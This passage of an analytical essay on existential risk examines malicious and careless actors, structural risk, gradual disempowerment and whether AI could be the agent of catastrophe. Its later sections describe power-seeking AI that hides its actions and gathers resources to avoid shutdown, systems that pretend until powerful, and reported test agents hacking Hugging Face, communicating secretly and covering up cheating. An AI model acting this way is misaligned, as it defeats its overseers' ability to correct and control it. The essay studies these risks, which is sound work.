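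The values of E and P would not stay constant either. If E grows at a steady rate r, a median of m years calculated with constant E falls to ln(1 + rm)/r. At 2 percent growth a year, 39 years becomes about 29. Longer medians shrink far more. A median of 3,900 years becomes about 220, by which time the number of capable people would have risen from 180,000 to about 14 million. So the reassuring rows of the table depend most on skills not spreading.

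Defences could push E down again, perhaps to zero, but Sotos doubts that they would keep it there. Each new method of attack might need its own remedy, and somebody would have to detect the attack, then test, manufacture and distribute the remedy before the biological agent had spread too far. This worry is reasonable for the next few decades but much weaker over thousands of years, because medicine could change radically in that time.

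Sotos also argues that letting P vary around its average can only shorten survival, so his figures are a best case. He is right if P varies between people, because the group could include one person who learned the technique in order to end civilization. That person's P would be close to 1, and the harmlessness of everyone else would not help. But if the variation reflects our ignorance of a value that everyone shares, it has the opposite effect. Suppose the four values in the table are equally likely. Putting their average, about 1 in 3.6 million, into the equation gives civilization less than a 1 percent chance of lasting a century. Calculating the chance for each value and then averaging the results gives about 50 percent. The second method is correct because civilization is fairly safe under two of the four values.

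### What halving the residual would achieve

Bostrom thinks halving the number of malicious people would remove only about 5 or 10 percent of Type-1 risk, much less than we would expect if the danger depended on their number.

His reason is that nobody knows how destructive the next black ball would be. If a technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks the true number is roughly equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed is then as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000.

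A residual of 1,000 people who can all use the technology will devastate civilization if the number needed is 1,000 or fewer. Cutting the residual to 500 saves civilization only if the number needed is between 500 and 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, this gap is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 orders of magnitude. The full range from 1 to 1,000 covers three orders of magnitude, so the cut helps in 0.3/3, or 10 percent, of the cases. If the residual is a million people, the range covers six orders of magnitude, and halving the residual helps in 5 percent of the cases. Halving a residual of one in a million, or 8,000 people, helps in about 8 percent.

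In Sotos's model, by contrast, halving P halves the yearly hazard and doubles the median from 39 to 77 years. The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. Bostrom asks whether there are enough attackers, and assumes that those who can act eventually will. In Sotos's model one attacker is enough, and the question is how long it takes for one to act. Having fewer malicious people therefore always lengthens the expected wait, but whether that prevents the catastrophe depends on how long the danger lasts.

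Suppose a danger lasts a century, until a reliable defence ends it. If P is one in a billion, halving it cuts the risk over the century from 1.8 to 0.9 percent. If P is one in ten million, halving it cuts the risk from 83 to 59 percent. If P is one in a million, the risk stays above 99.9 percent even after P is halved, because at least one attack within the century would still be almost certain.

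If all four values in the earlier table are equally likely, halving the hazard lowers the risk from about 50 to 42 percent, a drop of 8 percentage points, or about a sixth of the starting risk. The drop resembles Bostrom's figure because both have the same cause. The possible hazards span about four orders of magnitude, and halving moves each one by only 0.3 orders of magnitude, so it changes the outcome only in the narrow range where the danger is neither slight nor overwhelming.

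The number of malicious people matters, as the second premise says it does, but the benefit of reducing it is not proportional to the reduction and is greatest where the risk is already low. Bostrom makes an exception for the first years of a new technology, when perhaps only the staff of one kind of laboratory can use it. With so few capable people, screening out a single destructive one could noticeably lower the risk.

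### Who would press the button

Whether P is closer to one in a million or one in a billion depends on what people want. Torres imagines that everyone on Earth has a doomsday button and asks who would press it on purpose. To cause extinction, a person would have to want everyone else dead and be suicidal, or at least indifferent to surviving.

This rules out most of the people governments call terrorists. Torres points out that the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. States also generally want to survive, and a regime that hopes to rule more territory needs living people to govern.

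The remaining human agents have different motives. Apocalyptic believers may think the world must be destroyed to be saved. Some radical environmentalists think the rest of nature would be better off without people. Torres adds negative utilitarians, who hold that morality is about minimizing suffering. Some versions of this view imply that the best act would be to end all life capable of suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart raised this implication in 1958 as an objection to the theory.

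People with private grievances, whom Torres calls idiosyncratic actors, are the hardest to predict. The two students who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 killed 13 people, but had also planted propane bombs that could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria. Torres thinks they would have pressed a button that would kill everybody. That is plausible, but it is a guess, because a person can want to murder classmates, and die doing it, without wanting to kill everybody.

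Rogue states are on the list because, although they are unlikely to want extinction, one that gained permanent and absolute control of the world could trap everyone in deprivation forever. Ted Kaczynski, the American bomber known as the Unabomber, similarly wanted to destroy industrial civilization rather than humanity, with human deaths as a possible side effect.

Such differences led Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, to separate these agents' aims from their motives. The four aims are to kill a large part of humanity, to destroy civilization, to trigger global violence or an apocalyptic war, and to cause human extinction. Two religious fanatics could have different aims, and one of them could share an aim with an environmentalist. This makes it harder to speak of a single P, because P must be higher for people who would accept a billion deaths than for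 those who want nobody left, and the first group could still end civilization. Torres also proposes combining this framework with Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", which starts from the question of who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe happened.

### Aum Shinrikyo and other attempts

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo came closest to combining apocalyptic aims with a serious search for weapons. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) recount in *Existential Terrorism* that the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult had to bring about the apocalypse. After failing to win a seat in Japan's parliament, the cult turned to violence and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as a device for causing earthquakes. On 20 March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

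Even Asahara did not want everyone dead. According to CISAC's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, he hoped to provoke a nuclear Armageddon that a few of the faithful would survive. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* describes a similar plan from the 1970s by RISE, a Chicago group that wanted to destroy humanity and then repopulate the Earth with a small number of environmentally conscious revolutionaries. By contrast, 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves in 1997, believing that they would board an alien spacecraft, but did not try to kill anyone else. Torres found no notable group that had wanted both its own death and everyone else's.

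There are at least some statistics on the people who share neither wish. In *How big are risks from non-state actors?*, Rose Hadshar compiled rates of terrorist attacks using the Global Terrorism Database for 2010 to 2019. Worldwide there was about one attack a year for every 700,000 people, and in Western countries about one for every 3 million. Rates differed greatly between groups. They were about 60 per million among self-described Northern Irish nationalists and below 0.1 per million among British and American environmentalists. Hadshar warns against ranking the groups by these figures, partly because the definitions are not comparable.

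These rates make Cooper's value of P look high. One in ten million is about a third of the Western rate for terrorist attacks of every kind, most of which kill nobody. Hadshar concludes that attacks meant to wipe out humanity must be far rarer than attacks in general, but does not estimate how much rarer. If, for illustration, one attack in a thousand had that aim, P would be about 1 in 700 million at the worldwide rate and 1 in 3 billion at the Western one. With 180,000 capable people, the median survival time would be roughly 2,700 and 11,600 years respectively. These figures leave out accidents.

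There have been too few biological attacks to calculate a meaningful separate rate. The deadliest by an individual or small group in modern times, the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001, killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines for the US Army. The case shows that one of the few people with the right training may be dangerous, but anthrax does not readily spread from person to person, and the sender was evidently not trying to kill everyone. Among violent actors recorded between 1990 and 2016, the type of actor and its ideology were the best predictors of who sought biological weapons, so a single average P for all geneticists probably hides most of the differences that matter.

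### Rare and usually incompetent

All this supports a fairly strong objection to worrying about malicious individuals. Almost nobody wants human extinction, and the few who do can rarely carry out a long, difficult scientific project in secret. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term. In the past, such people's ambitions have vastly exceeded their abilities.

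The objection is stronger for groups than for individuals. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider it almost certain that, out of 8 billion people, at least a handful will want to exterminate humanity because of delusion, despair or a private system of belief. At present, though, an individual would find this much harder to do than a group would, and the members of a group have to share the motive. Private delusions are hard to share. Ideologies are easier to share, but few call for the end of the world, and many believers in those that do are content to wait for God or nature to bring it about. A group also has more people who might lose their nerve or talk to the police.

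Attackers without a large team could try to use other people's weapons, for instance by feeding false signals into a state's early-warning system or staging an attack that seems to come from its rival. They might also stop a rescue. If an asteroid were on course for the Earth, one saboteur inside the deflection mission could doom everyone. But one malicious person could be enough only if political leaders reacted as the attackers hoped, or if an asteroid arrived at the right time, and the attackers control neither.

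The best reply to the objection concerns biology, where the work is coming to require less skill. By 2017 a research group at the University of Alberta in Canada had synthesized horsepox, a harmless relative of the smallpox virus, and teams of students now do genetic engineering that only experts in advanced laboratories could do a few years earlier. Some of the experts Kallenborn and Ackerman cite see lasting technical obstacles, while others think engineered threats are almost certain to appear. AI may further reduce the skill needed. If one person could eventually do the work alone, the difficulty of recruiting a like-minded team would no longer offer protection.

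Past attacks may also be a poor guide to who would carry out future ones. Torres suggests that some people would become dangerous only once world-destroying technology was widely available. A negative utilitarian has no reason to bomb a railway station, since this would add to suffering, and so would never appear in a database of terrorism. The same person might think it merciful to use a reliable means of extinction. No one knows how many people hold this view and would act on it, and the few philosophers who have defended it have not tried to cause extinction.

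For the present, the objection seems to me to be mostly right.

It rests on two facts about today: very few people could make such a weapon, and nobody with the skill is known to have tried. The second fact puts only a loose upper limit on P. Even if all 180,000 of Sotos's authors had been able to end civilization for the past ten years and none had done so, this would rule out only values of P above about 1 in 600,000, at 95 percent confidence. P could still be one in a million, which gives a median of four years, or one in a billion, which gives a median of 3,900 years.

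## Carelessness and ordinary incentives

Hardly anyone wants humanity to die out, but anyone who works with a dangerous technology can make a mistake, so Torres thinks that far more people could cause an existential catastrophe by accident than would cause one on purpose. The argument's second premise covers careless people as well as malicious ones, but it leaves out people who understand the danger, wish nobody harm, and go ahead anyway because of what they expect others to do.

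### Escaped viruses and a false alarm

In 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus began to spread in China and the Soviet Union, and then around the world. It was genetically almost identical to viruses from around 1950 that had since disappeared. Influenza viruses mutate constantly, so it would have changed a great deal if it had been infecting people or animals during those decades. Most likely it had been kept frozen. Researchers still disagree about whether it escaped from a laboratory or came from a vaccine trial that used insufficiently weakened virus. Either way, somebody probably made a mistake, and the virus's descendants circulated for about 30 years.

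Torres also mentions a suggestion that a laboratory mistake in the 1970s may have led to the 2009 swine flu pandemic. That link is doubtful, because the 2009 virus's genes came from influenza viruses in pigs. In a better example from Torres, a laboratory of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accidentally contaminated a fairly harmless influenza sample with H5N1 bird flu, which had killed 386 people since 2003.

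Small failures of containment are common. From 2004 to 2010, American laboratories licensed to hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins sent the government 727 reports of theft, loss or release, about two a week. A release could be as minor as a spill outside a safety cabinet. Eleven workers became infected, but none died or infected anyone else. In 2004, however, a researcher at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS at work and passed it to her mother, who died, and to a nurse, who infected others. Quarantine ended the outbreak at nine cases. So a typical laboratory accident harms nobody, and the danger comes from the rare one that involves a contagious pathogen and goes unnoticed long enough to spread.

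Nuclear forces have also had accidents. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the North American air defence headquarters, showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighter planes took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes, whereas nobody could have called back the 1977 virus. Bostrom notes that scholars still dispute how close the Cold War came to nuclear war, and that some think avoiding it took a good deal of luck. The 1979 alarm supports both sides, since the mistake was elementary but the checks worked.

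### Twenty careful groups

A disaster can also follow when everyone has been reasonably careful. Suppose that 20 research groups independently discover how to make a virus more contagious, and each has to decide whether to publish. Publication by even one group would do more harm than good. All 20 groups want to do what is best for the world, but each has a 5 percent chance of misjudging the danger and publishing. The chance that all of them judge correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, so there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one group publishes.

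*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises when several well-meaning agents can each take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on its own judgement. Somebody will take the step more often than is best, because the decision effectively falls to whichever agent most underestimates the harm. The EA Forum's entry on the curse lists as examples the introduction of rabbits to Australia, leaks about weapons technology, and the possibility that one country might try to cool the planet on its own.

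Calling the group that publishes careless would be unfair, because being right 95 percent of the time is good for such a difficult judgement. Making each group more careful would reduce the chance of publication, but sharing the decision would reduce it more. Halving the error rate to 2.5 percent would lower the chance from 64 to 40 percent. Requiring at least one other group to have independently reached the same conclusion would instead lower it to 26 percent, and requiring two others would lower it to 8 percent.

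These figures assume that the groups make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same flawed risk assessment, they would all be wrong together 5 percent of the time. That would remove the curse, but asking the other groups for their opinions would no longer help.

Requiring agreement can also prevent beneficial publications. Suppose publication would be beneficial, and each group has only a 5 percent chance of realizing this. If any group can publish alone, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. If three must agree, the chance of publication falls to 8 percent. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes an admission by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly support such a rule. The admission matters for most scientific decisions, because people can usually correct mistakes later, but it matters less for steps that nobody can undo.

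### Dangerous technologies in ordinary hands

In Bostrom's example of bombs that anyone could make, the danger comes from a few people with very unusual motives. He also describes technologies that would be dangerous when used by people with ordinary motives.

In what Bostrom calls a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do it. His example is a nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker. From about the mid-1960s, each superpower could retaliate even after a surprise attack, largely because missile submarines were so hard to find. Bostrom imagines a world where submarines were easy to track, missile launches were very hard to detect, and one explosion could destroy other warheads over a much wider area. The side that struck first would then have destroyed the other and might have survived fairly unscathed.

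A leader who does not want a war could still be tempted to strike first if the rival would be unable to retaliate. Suppose, for illustration, that being attacked is a loss of 100 and attacking first is a loss of 10, for the guilt and the international hatred. If p is the probability that the rival will attack, waiting has an expected loss of 100p, so striking first looks better once p is above 10 percent. The rival can do the same calculation, so each side's fear gives the other a reason to be more afraid. If both sides can retaliate, striking first is also a loss of about 100, and waiting is better unless an attack is certain.

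In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people, none of whom needs to be powerful, each have an incentive to do something slightly harmful, and the combined effect devastates civilization. Bostrom's example is a world in which greenhouse gases warm the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. Suppose that a car journey is worth $10 to the driver and does $20 of damage, spread evenly over 8 billion people. The driver's own share of the damage is a few billionths of a dollar, so the journey is worthwhile to them, even though everyone would be better off if nobody made such journeys. One driver staying at home would not noticeably cool the planet.

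These two vulnerabilities do not depend on the apocalyptic residual. Warming is a problem because driving appeals to almost everybody, and it would not be one if only one person in a million drove. Reducing the number of malicious people would not reduce warming.

Bostrom reserves Type-0 for plain bad luck, where a technology has a hidden risk and its discoverers devastate civilization by accident. The accident counts only if they would have gone ahead even with perfect coordination among everyone involved, because they all believed the benefits outweighed the harms. An example would be a particle collider that unexpectedly turned the Earth into strange matter.

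Scientists can overlook something important. Before the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo in 1954, they predicted an explosion of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They assumed that only one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would contribute. The other contributed even more, and the explosion reached 15 megatons. Its fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the scientists got this calculation wrong and not the earlier one about whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

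### A 1 percent risk and a feared rival

Bostrom uses the 1942 worry about atmospheric ignition to show how hard it can be to separate bad luck from bad incentives. In his version, careful calculations leave a 1 percent chance that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the air and oceans and end all life. Ten more years of study would settle the question, but the Manhattan Project's leaders fear that Germany is building a bomb too and that Hitler would not stop for a 1 percent risk.

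About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1942, so a 1 percent chance of killing everyone amounts to 23 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. A leader might believe that a Nazi nuclear monopoly would kill 100 million people, and that testing first would make that monopoly 30 percentage points less likely. That leader would expect the test to save 30 million lives and would judge it worth the risk.

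The rival also weakens the case for waiting because if an American bomb can ignite the air, so can a German one. If Germany were certain to test a bomb, an American delay would postpone the 1 percent risk without reducing it. A German leader could reason the same way about the Americans, so both sides might race even if both would prefer ten years of study.

If the air caught fire, it would be an accident, since nobody wanted it. But it would not clearly be a Type-0 accident, because the two sides might well have waited if they could have trusted each other. Bostrom says the case fits Type-2a, with a risk of harm instead of certain harm. "Careless" is a poor description of leaders who have calculated the danger and thought hard about it, and "malicious" is a worse one. They might also be mistaken about their rival; the real German project never came close to producing a bomb.

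### What would change if one person behaved better

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, identify structural risk by asking how much safer things would be if one agent had behaved differently. People who worry about misuse want to change or stop a malicious user, and people who worry about accidents want a more careful engineer. With a structural risk, changing one agent leaves the danger about the same. Likewise, if a slope is steep enough for an avalanche, stopping one skier does not make the slope safe, because another skier may trigger the avalanche.

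One of their examples is the European railways of 1914. The railways worked as intended and nobody misused them, but their timetables interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilize their armies quickly and completely or not at all. According to a well-known but disputed explanation of the First World War, this helped turn a crisis among largely defensive and uncertain governments into a general war.

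AI could put similar pressure on nuclear powers. If it became good enough at finding missile submarines by combining data from many sensors, it would bring the world closer to Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that a resulting war might not involve any AI systems.

Competition also affects how people build AI. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's vision system, which commentators first blamed, had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. But engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they worried that a car that braked too readily would look worse than competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same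 pressure.

The same thing can happen between countries. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, said he thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. Every country could sincerely hold this policy and still end up with autonomous weapons if each suspected the others of having started.

The Uber crash involved both bad incentives and a poor decision to switch off the brake. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* therefore treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, rather than as a separate category alongside misuse and accidents. On this view, it makes sense to ask how much a particular risk would fall if the incentives changed, but not what percentage of AI risk is structural.

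### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed account of a structural existential risk from AI. In its scenario, no AI system seizes power. The paper starts from the observation that economies and states need people, which is part of why they serve people reasonably well. Labour receives about 60 percent of US national income, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives even dictators a reason to keep many of their subjects healthy and educated.

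Suppose that AI systems become better and cheaper than people at almost every job. A company that insists on human decisions becomes slower and more expensive than its competitors. As wages fall, people lose influence as workers and customers. A state that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Citizens could try to use the state to protect their incomes, but the companies could use their growing wealth to influence it. People would also lose influence over culture if machines produced most of what they read and watch and provided much of their companionship.

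Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, perhaps through public payments, but no longer decide what the economy is for. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food and energy because AI systems outbid them for land and other resources. Either would be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent. Making each AI system do what its developer intends would not prevent either outcome, because an obedient system could still replace a worker. Both outcomes could also happen without anyone being careless. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, with no single defining event.

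*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a more violent route. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions caused by AI gradually weaken society until an event that a healthier society might have survived triggers an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with the "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligence causes a sudden catastrophe. In her 2040 scenario, fabricated news has made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust in government, and automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025.

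The world in Kasirzadeh's scenario also contains many malicious people, including cybercriminals who break into household devices and laboratories that use AI to design pathogens. The scenario is therefore weaker evidence than *Gradual Disempowerment* that a catastrophe could happen without malice, but it shows how limited crimes could add up to a collapse of civilization that none of the criminals intended or could have caused alone.

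Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that either story would unfold as described. Both contain feedback that makes matters worse and almost none that makes them better, as though people would not organize to prevent disaster. Past technologies have provoked strong opposition, and there is no obvious reason AI would be different. Kulveit and colleagues do expect resistance, but think it would fail because the pressures on the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another.

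Much depends on how fast the change happens. Suppose one of 100 equally large companies gives up human oversight. If it grows by 8 percent a year while the others grow by 3 percent, it needs about 97 years to match the combined size of the others, which leaves plenty of time for strikes, elections and new laws. If it grows by 23 percent a year, it needs about 26 years. If other companies copied it, both periods would be shorter. So Jedlička gives a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is likely, at least if it is slow.

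The objection does not show that disempowerment would need a villain. Jedlička's own example of how expectations shape events is a bank run, in which customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Once others have started withdrawing, each customer has good reason to hurry.

### Whether somebody is always to blame

All these stories contain people who could have chosen differently. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, makes this point about climate change, the standard example of a harm to which everyone contributes. Ten countries account for more than 75 percent of all emissions to date. Between 1990 and 2015, the richest 1 percent of people produced 15 percent of emissions, and the richest tenth produced 52 percent. For decades, fossil fuel companies paid for misleading science and lobbied against climate policy. Kemp writes that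 ExxonMobil and others promoted the idea that "we are all to blame" to shift responsibility to consumers.

Kemp also disputes the model behind Type-2b, the usual assumption that each country would pay heavily to cut its own emissions while everyone shared the benefits. Cleaner air and cheaper energy mostly benefit the country that makes the cuts, and Kemp thinks these gains generally exceed the costs. If so, the failure to act is due less to a collective trap than to a powerful minority that profits from delay. Kemp extends the argument to other technologies. In remarks in Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he includes AI among the threats that only a few secretive, wealthy and powerful groups produce.

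The words people use can hide this responsibility. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects that "accident" makes a risk sound unpredictable when it was obvious and nobody took it seriously enough. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that "structural" is worse here, because it suggests that no particular person or organization was at fault. Krueger, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, called this a good point. But he worried that talk of accidents would lead people to think developers only needed to be more careful, when competition would keep pushing them to be less careful.

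Lawyers have a finer scale, which one of the comments on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* recommends.

| Degree of fault | What the person wanted or knew | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the harm | A sect that releases a pathogen to end the world |
| Oblique intent | Knew that the harm would follow | A company that sells a product it knows will poison people |
| Recklessness | Knew that it might follow | Leaders who test a bomb despite a known 1 percent risk to all life |
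| Negligence | Should have known | A technician who loads training data into a live warning system without checking |
| Accident | Could not have been expected to know | Physicists whose collider destroys the Earth after a sound safety review |

"Malicious or careless" covers the top two rows and negligence fairly well. It fits recklessness poorly, because someone can think carefully and accept a small chance of catastrophe without accepting the catastrophe itself. It also doesn't fit the driver well, who knows that emissions do harm but that one journey makes no noticeable difference.

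Kemp is right that there is plenty of blame in these cases, but that doesn't show the harm depended on the people at fault. *Who shapes global risk*, which largely agrees with Kemp, says that the institutions responsible probably do not want to ruin the world, and that they accept the risks because of profit and competition. A new chief executive would face the same shareholders and rivals. Even if the richest tenth of humanity had emitted nothing between 1990 and 2015, 48 percent of the emissions would have remained.

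Still, people shape incentives and can change them. Fossil fuel companies spent a great deal of money shaping the laws and public opinion that made their business profitable, so holding them responsible is one way to change those incentives. It also helps that there are few of these companies. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987 as a case in which nations cooperated to limit the unintended effects of a technology. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and a small number of companies made most of those chemicals. The treaty changed what all of these companies were allowed to sell, so it did not depend on their managers becoming kinder.

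## Whether an AI system could be the agent itself

The argument's third premise is that an advanced AI system could itself make a decision like declaring war. Interlocking railway timetables may have hurried governments into the First World War, but the governments still made that decision. Torres expects any machine with at least human-level intelligence to be capable of such decisions. Carlsmith's argument requires a more specific set of abilities, as well as several failures by the people who build and use the machine.

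### Six steps to catastrophe

Carlsmith worries about AI systems that plan in pursuit of objectives and have strategic awareness, so their plans can take account of their own power. These systems also have advanced capabilities, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.

Neither skill nor planning alone is enough to make an AI system this kind of threat. A program that predicts protein shapes better than any chemist does not plan anything. A system that planned and understood power but had no useful skills might try to escape its operators and would probably fail. General intelligence is a poor threshold because a system could have all three properties without matching people at everything, and one that knew more than any person would not pose this threat if it never made plans.

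Carlsmith then sets out six steps. In 2021 he gave each a probability, on the assumption that the steps before it had come true.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% |
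| Some systems in use do seek power, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5 percent. Carlsmith called the estimate subjective and highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 percent. Someone who now regards the first step as certain would get about 8 percent from the other five figures. The two estimates of 40 percent lower the total the most, since the other four multiply to 32 percent. One concerns whether well-behaved systems are much harder to build, and the other whether people could stop badly behaved ones in time.

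An AI system might seek power to keep people from stopping it before it achieves its objective. For example, a company might use a system to raise a factory's output, but the objective the system acquires in training might differ slightly from what the company meant. The system might then raise output by ignoring safety. Managers who noticed would correct it or switch it off, and it would fall short of its objective. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to hide what it is doing and to acquire money, computing power or passwords that would make it harder to stop.

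Carlsmith calls such behaviour misaligned because it is competent but unintended. It is more like an employee stealing from the company. A trading system that buys the wrong shares while trying to make money for its owner is incompetent rather than misaligned.

Vold and Harris reconstruct an older version of the argument. It relies on the *orthogonality thesis*, that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals, and the *instrumental convergence thesis*, that almost any intelligent system is likely to adopt certain subgoals, whatever its final goals are. A further premise is that an AI system could gain a decisive advantage over human intelligence. In the classic account, it does this by designing a better version of itself, which then designs a better one still. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has speculated that a "wall of complexity" might stop this process. A system might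 also find that further improvement was not worth the resources it required.

Even if all its premises are true, the older version of the argument shows only that it is *possible* to build an AI system that threatens humanity. Carlsmith's argument does not require runaway self-improvement or a single dominant machine, because the failures of many systems could add up. It does require that people build and use such systems, which is a claim about economics as much as about technology.

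### Neither consciousness nor hostility

None of the six steps mentions consciousness. Carlsmith's test for planning is about predicting behaviour, so a system can pass it whether or not it feels anything. Vold and Harris complain that films about AI takeovers misrepresent the concern by showing conscious machines that decide to destroy humans.

An AI system also would not need to be hostile to be the agent of a catastrophe, as Torres said of superintelligence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that catastrophic behaviour does not imply malevolent intent, because a badly specified objective or an unexpected generalization from training can also produce it. An AI system that foresaw that its plan would kill everyone and went ahead would be doing something that would make a person count as a malicious actor, whatever the person's feelings.

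In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) finds little evidence that the agents acted "of their own volition", but accepts that they communicated in secret, violated instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating. The article may well be right if volition means conscious desire, but the third premise does not require conscious desire. The behavior it lists is evidence of volition in the weaker sense of choosing actions that nobody asked for. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* (2026) gives a simpler explanation for the deceit. A system that is trying to get a good grade and has found a shortcut can conceal the shortcut because that helps it get the grade.

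### A tool under human control

The best-known case against the third premise is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute paper by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's environment, and argue that people can decide how much power a capable system gets. People who fear superintelligence usually assume it will gain great power, so they concentrate on giving it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining that power.

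People can control an AI system without approving its every action, which would be slow and would soon become a formality. Operators can audit the system before using it and monitor it afterwards. They can give it access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety limit. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of supervising AI in these ways, because poorly controlled systems will make too many errors to be profitable.

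Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to a thought experiment in which an AI system told to make as many paperclips as possible seizes the world's resources to do so. They say nobody would give a system that much influence before it had proved itself in less important jobs. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it. But a cleverer system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. They regard this as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception.

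They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research may show the true risk is zero. The asteroid YR4 posed a similar kind of risk. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, and further measurements settled the matter. But a speculative risk is not necessarily small, and the astronomers were right to keep measuring.

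History partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* (2024) records the objection that people do not generally lose power by owning software far superior to them, even when it makes many decisions for them. But that software had no strategic awareness, so it could not have planned to keep or extend its role.

Part of the disagreement is about whether control would be enough if a system's aims were bad. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* says it would not. The paperclip reply is vulnerable here because it depends on a system receiving power gradually, from people who have checked its work. A system that can break into computers may not have to wait to be given power. In a later essay in their newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption by organizations does not protect against human attackers,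 who do not need an organization's permission to do harm. Slow adoption would not protect against an AI system that attacked either, for the same reason.

Market discipline has limits too. Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars, where the cautious company Waymo did well while the less careful Cruise and Uber gave up or sold their projects. Customers and regulators can see a car crash and know whose car it was. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that market discipline worked much less well for social media, whose harms are hard to trace to a product. A system that hid its aims would be even harder for markets to discipline. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although military systems are the AI systems most likely to be given weapons.

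Kapoor and Narayanan wrote *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* in September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face and similar events, to find a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. The term "loss-of-control incidents" in the title implies that AI systems have escaped their operators' control, at least for a while. These escapes don't mean that control must eventually fail. Banks still use vaults despite robberies, but a bank can survive a robbery and learn from it, while people might not get a second try with a sufficiently capable AI system.

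### Systems that have no goals

Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that developers could avoid the problem by building AI systems that do not pursue goals. Translating a text or classifying a protein does not seem to require planning, and specialized systems may gain little from a broad understanding of the world. He also thinks people have often been wrong when they predicted that a machine would need the same abilities humans use for a task.

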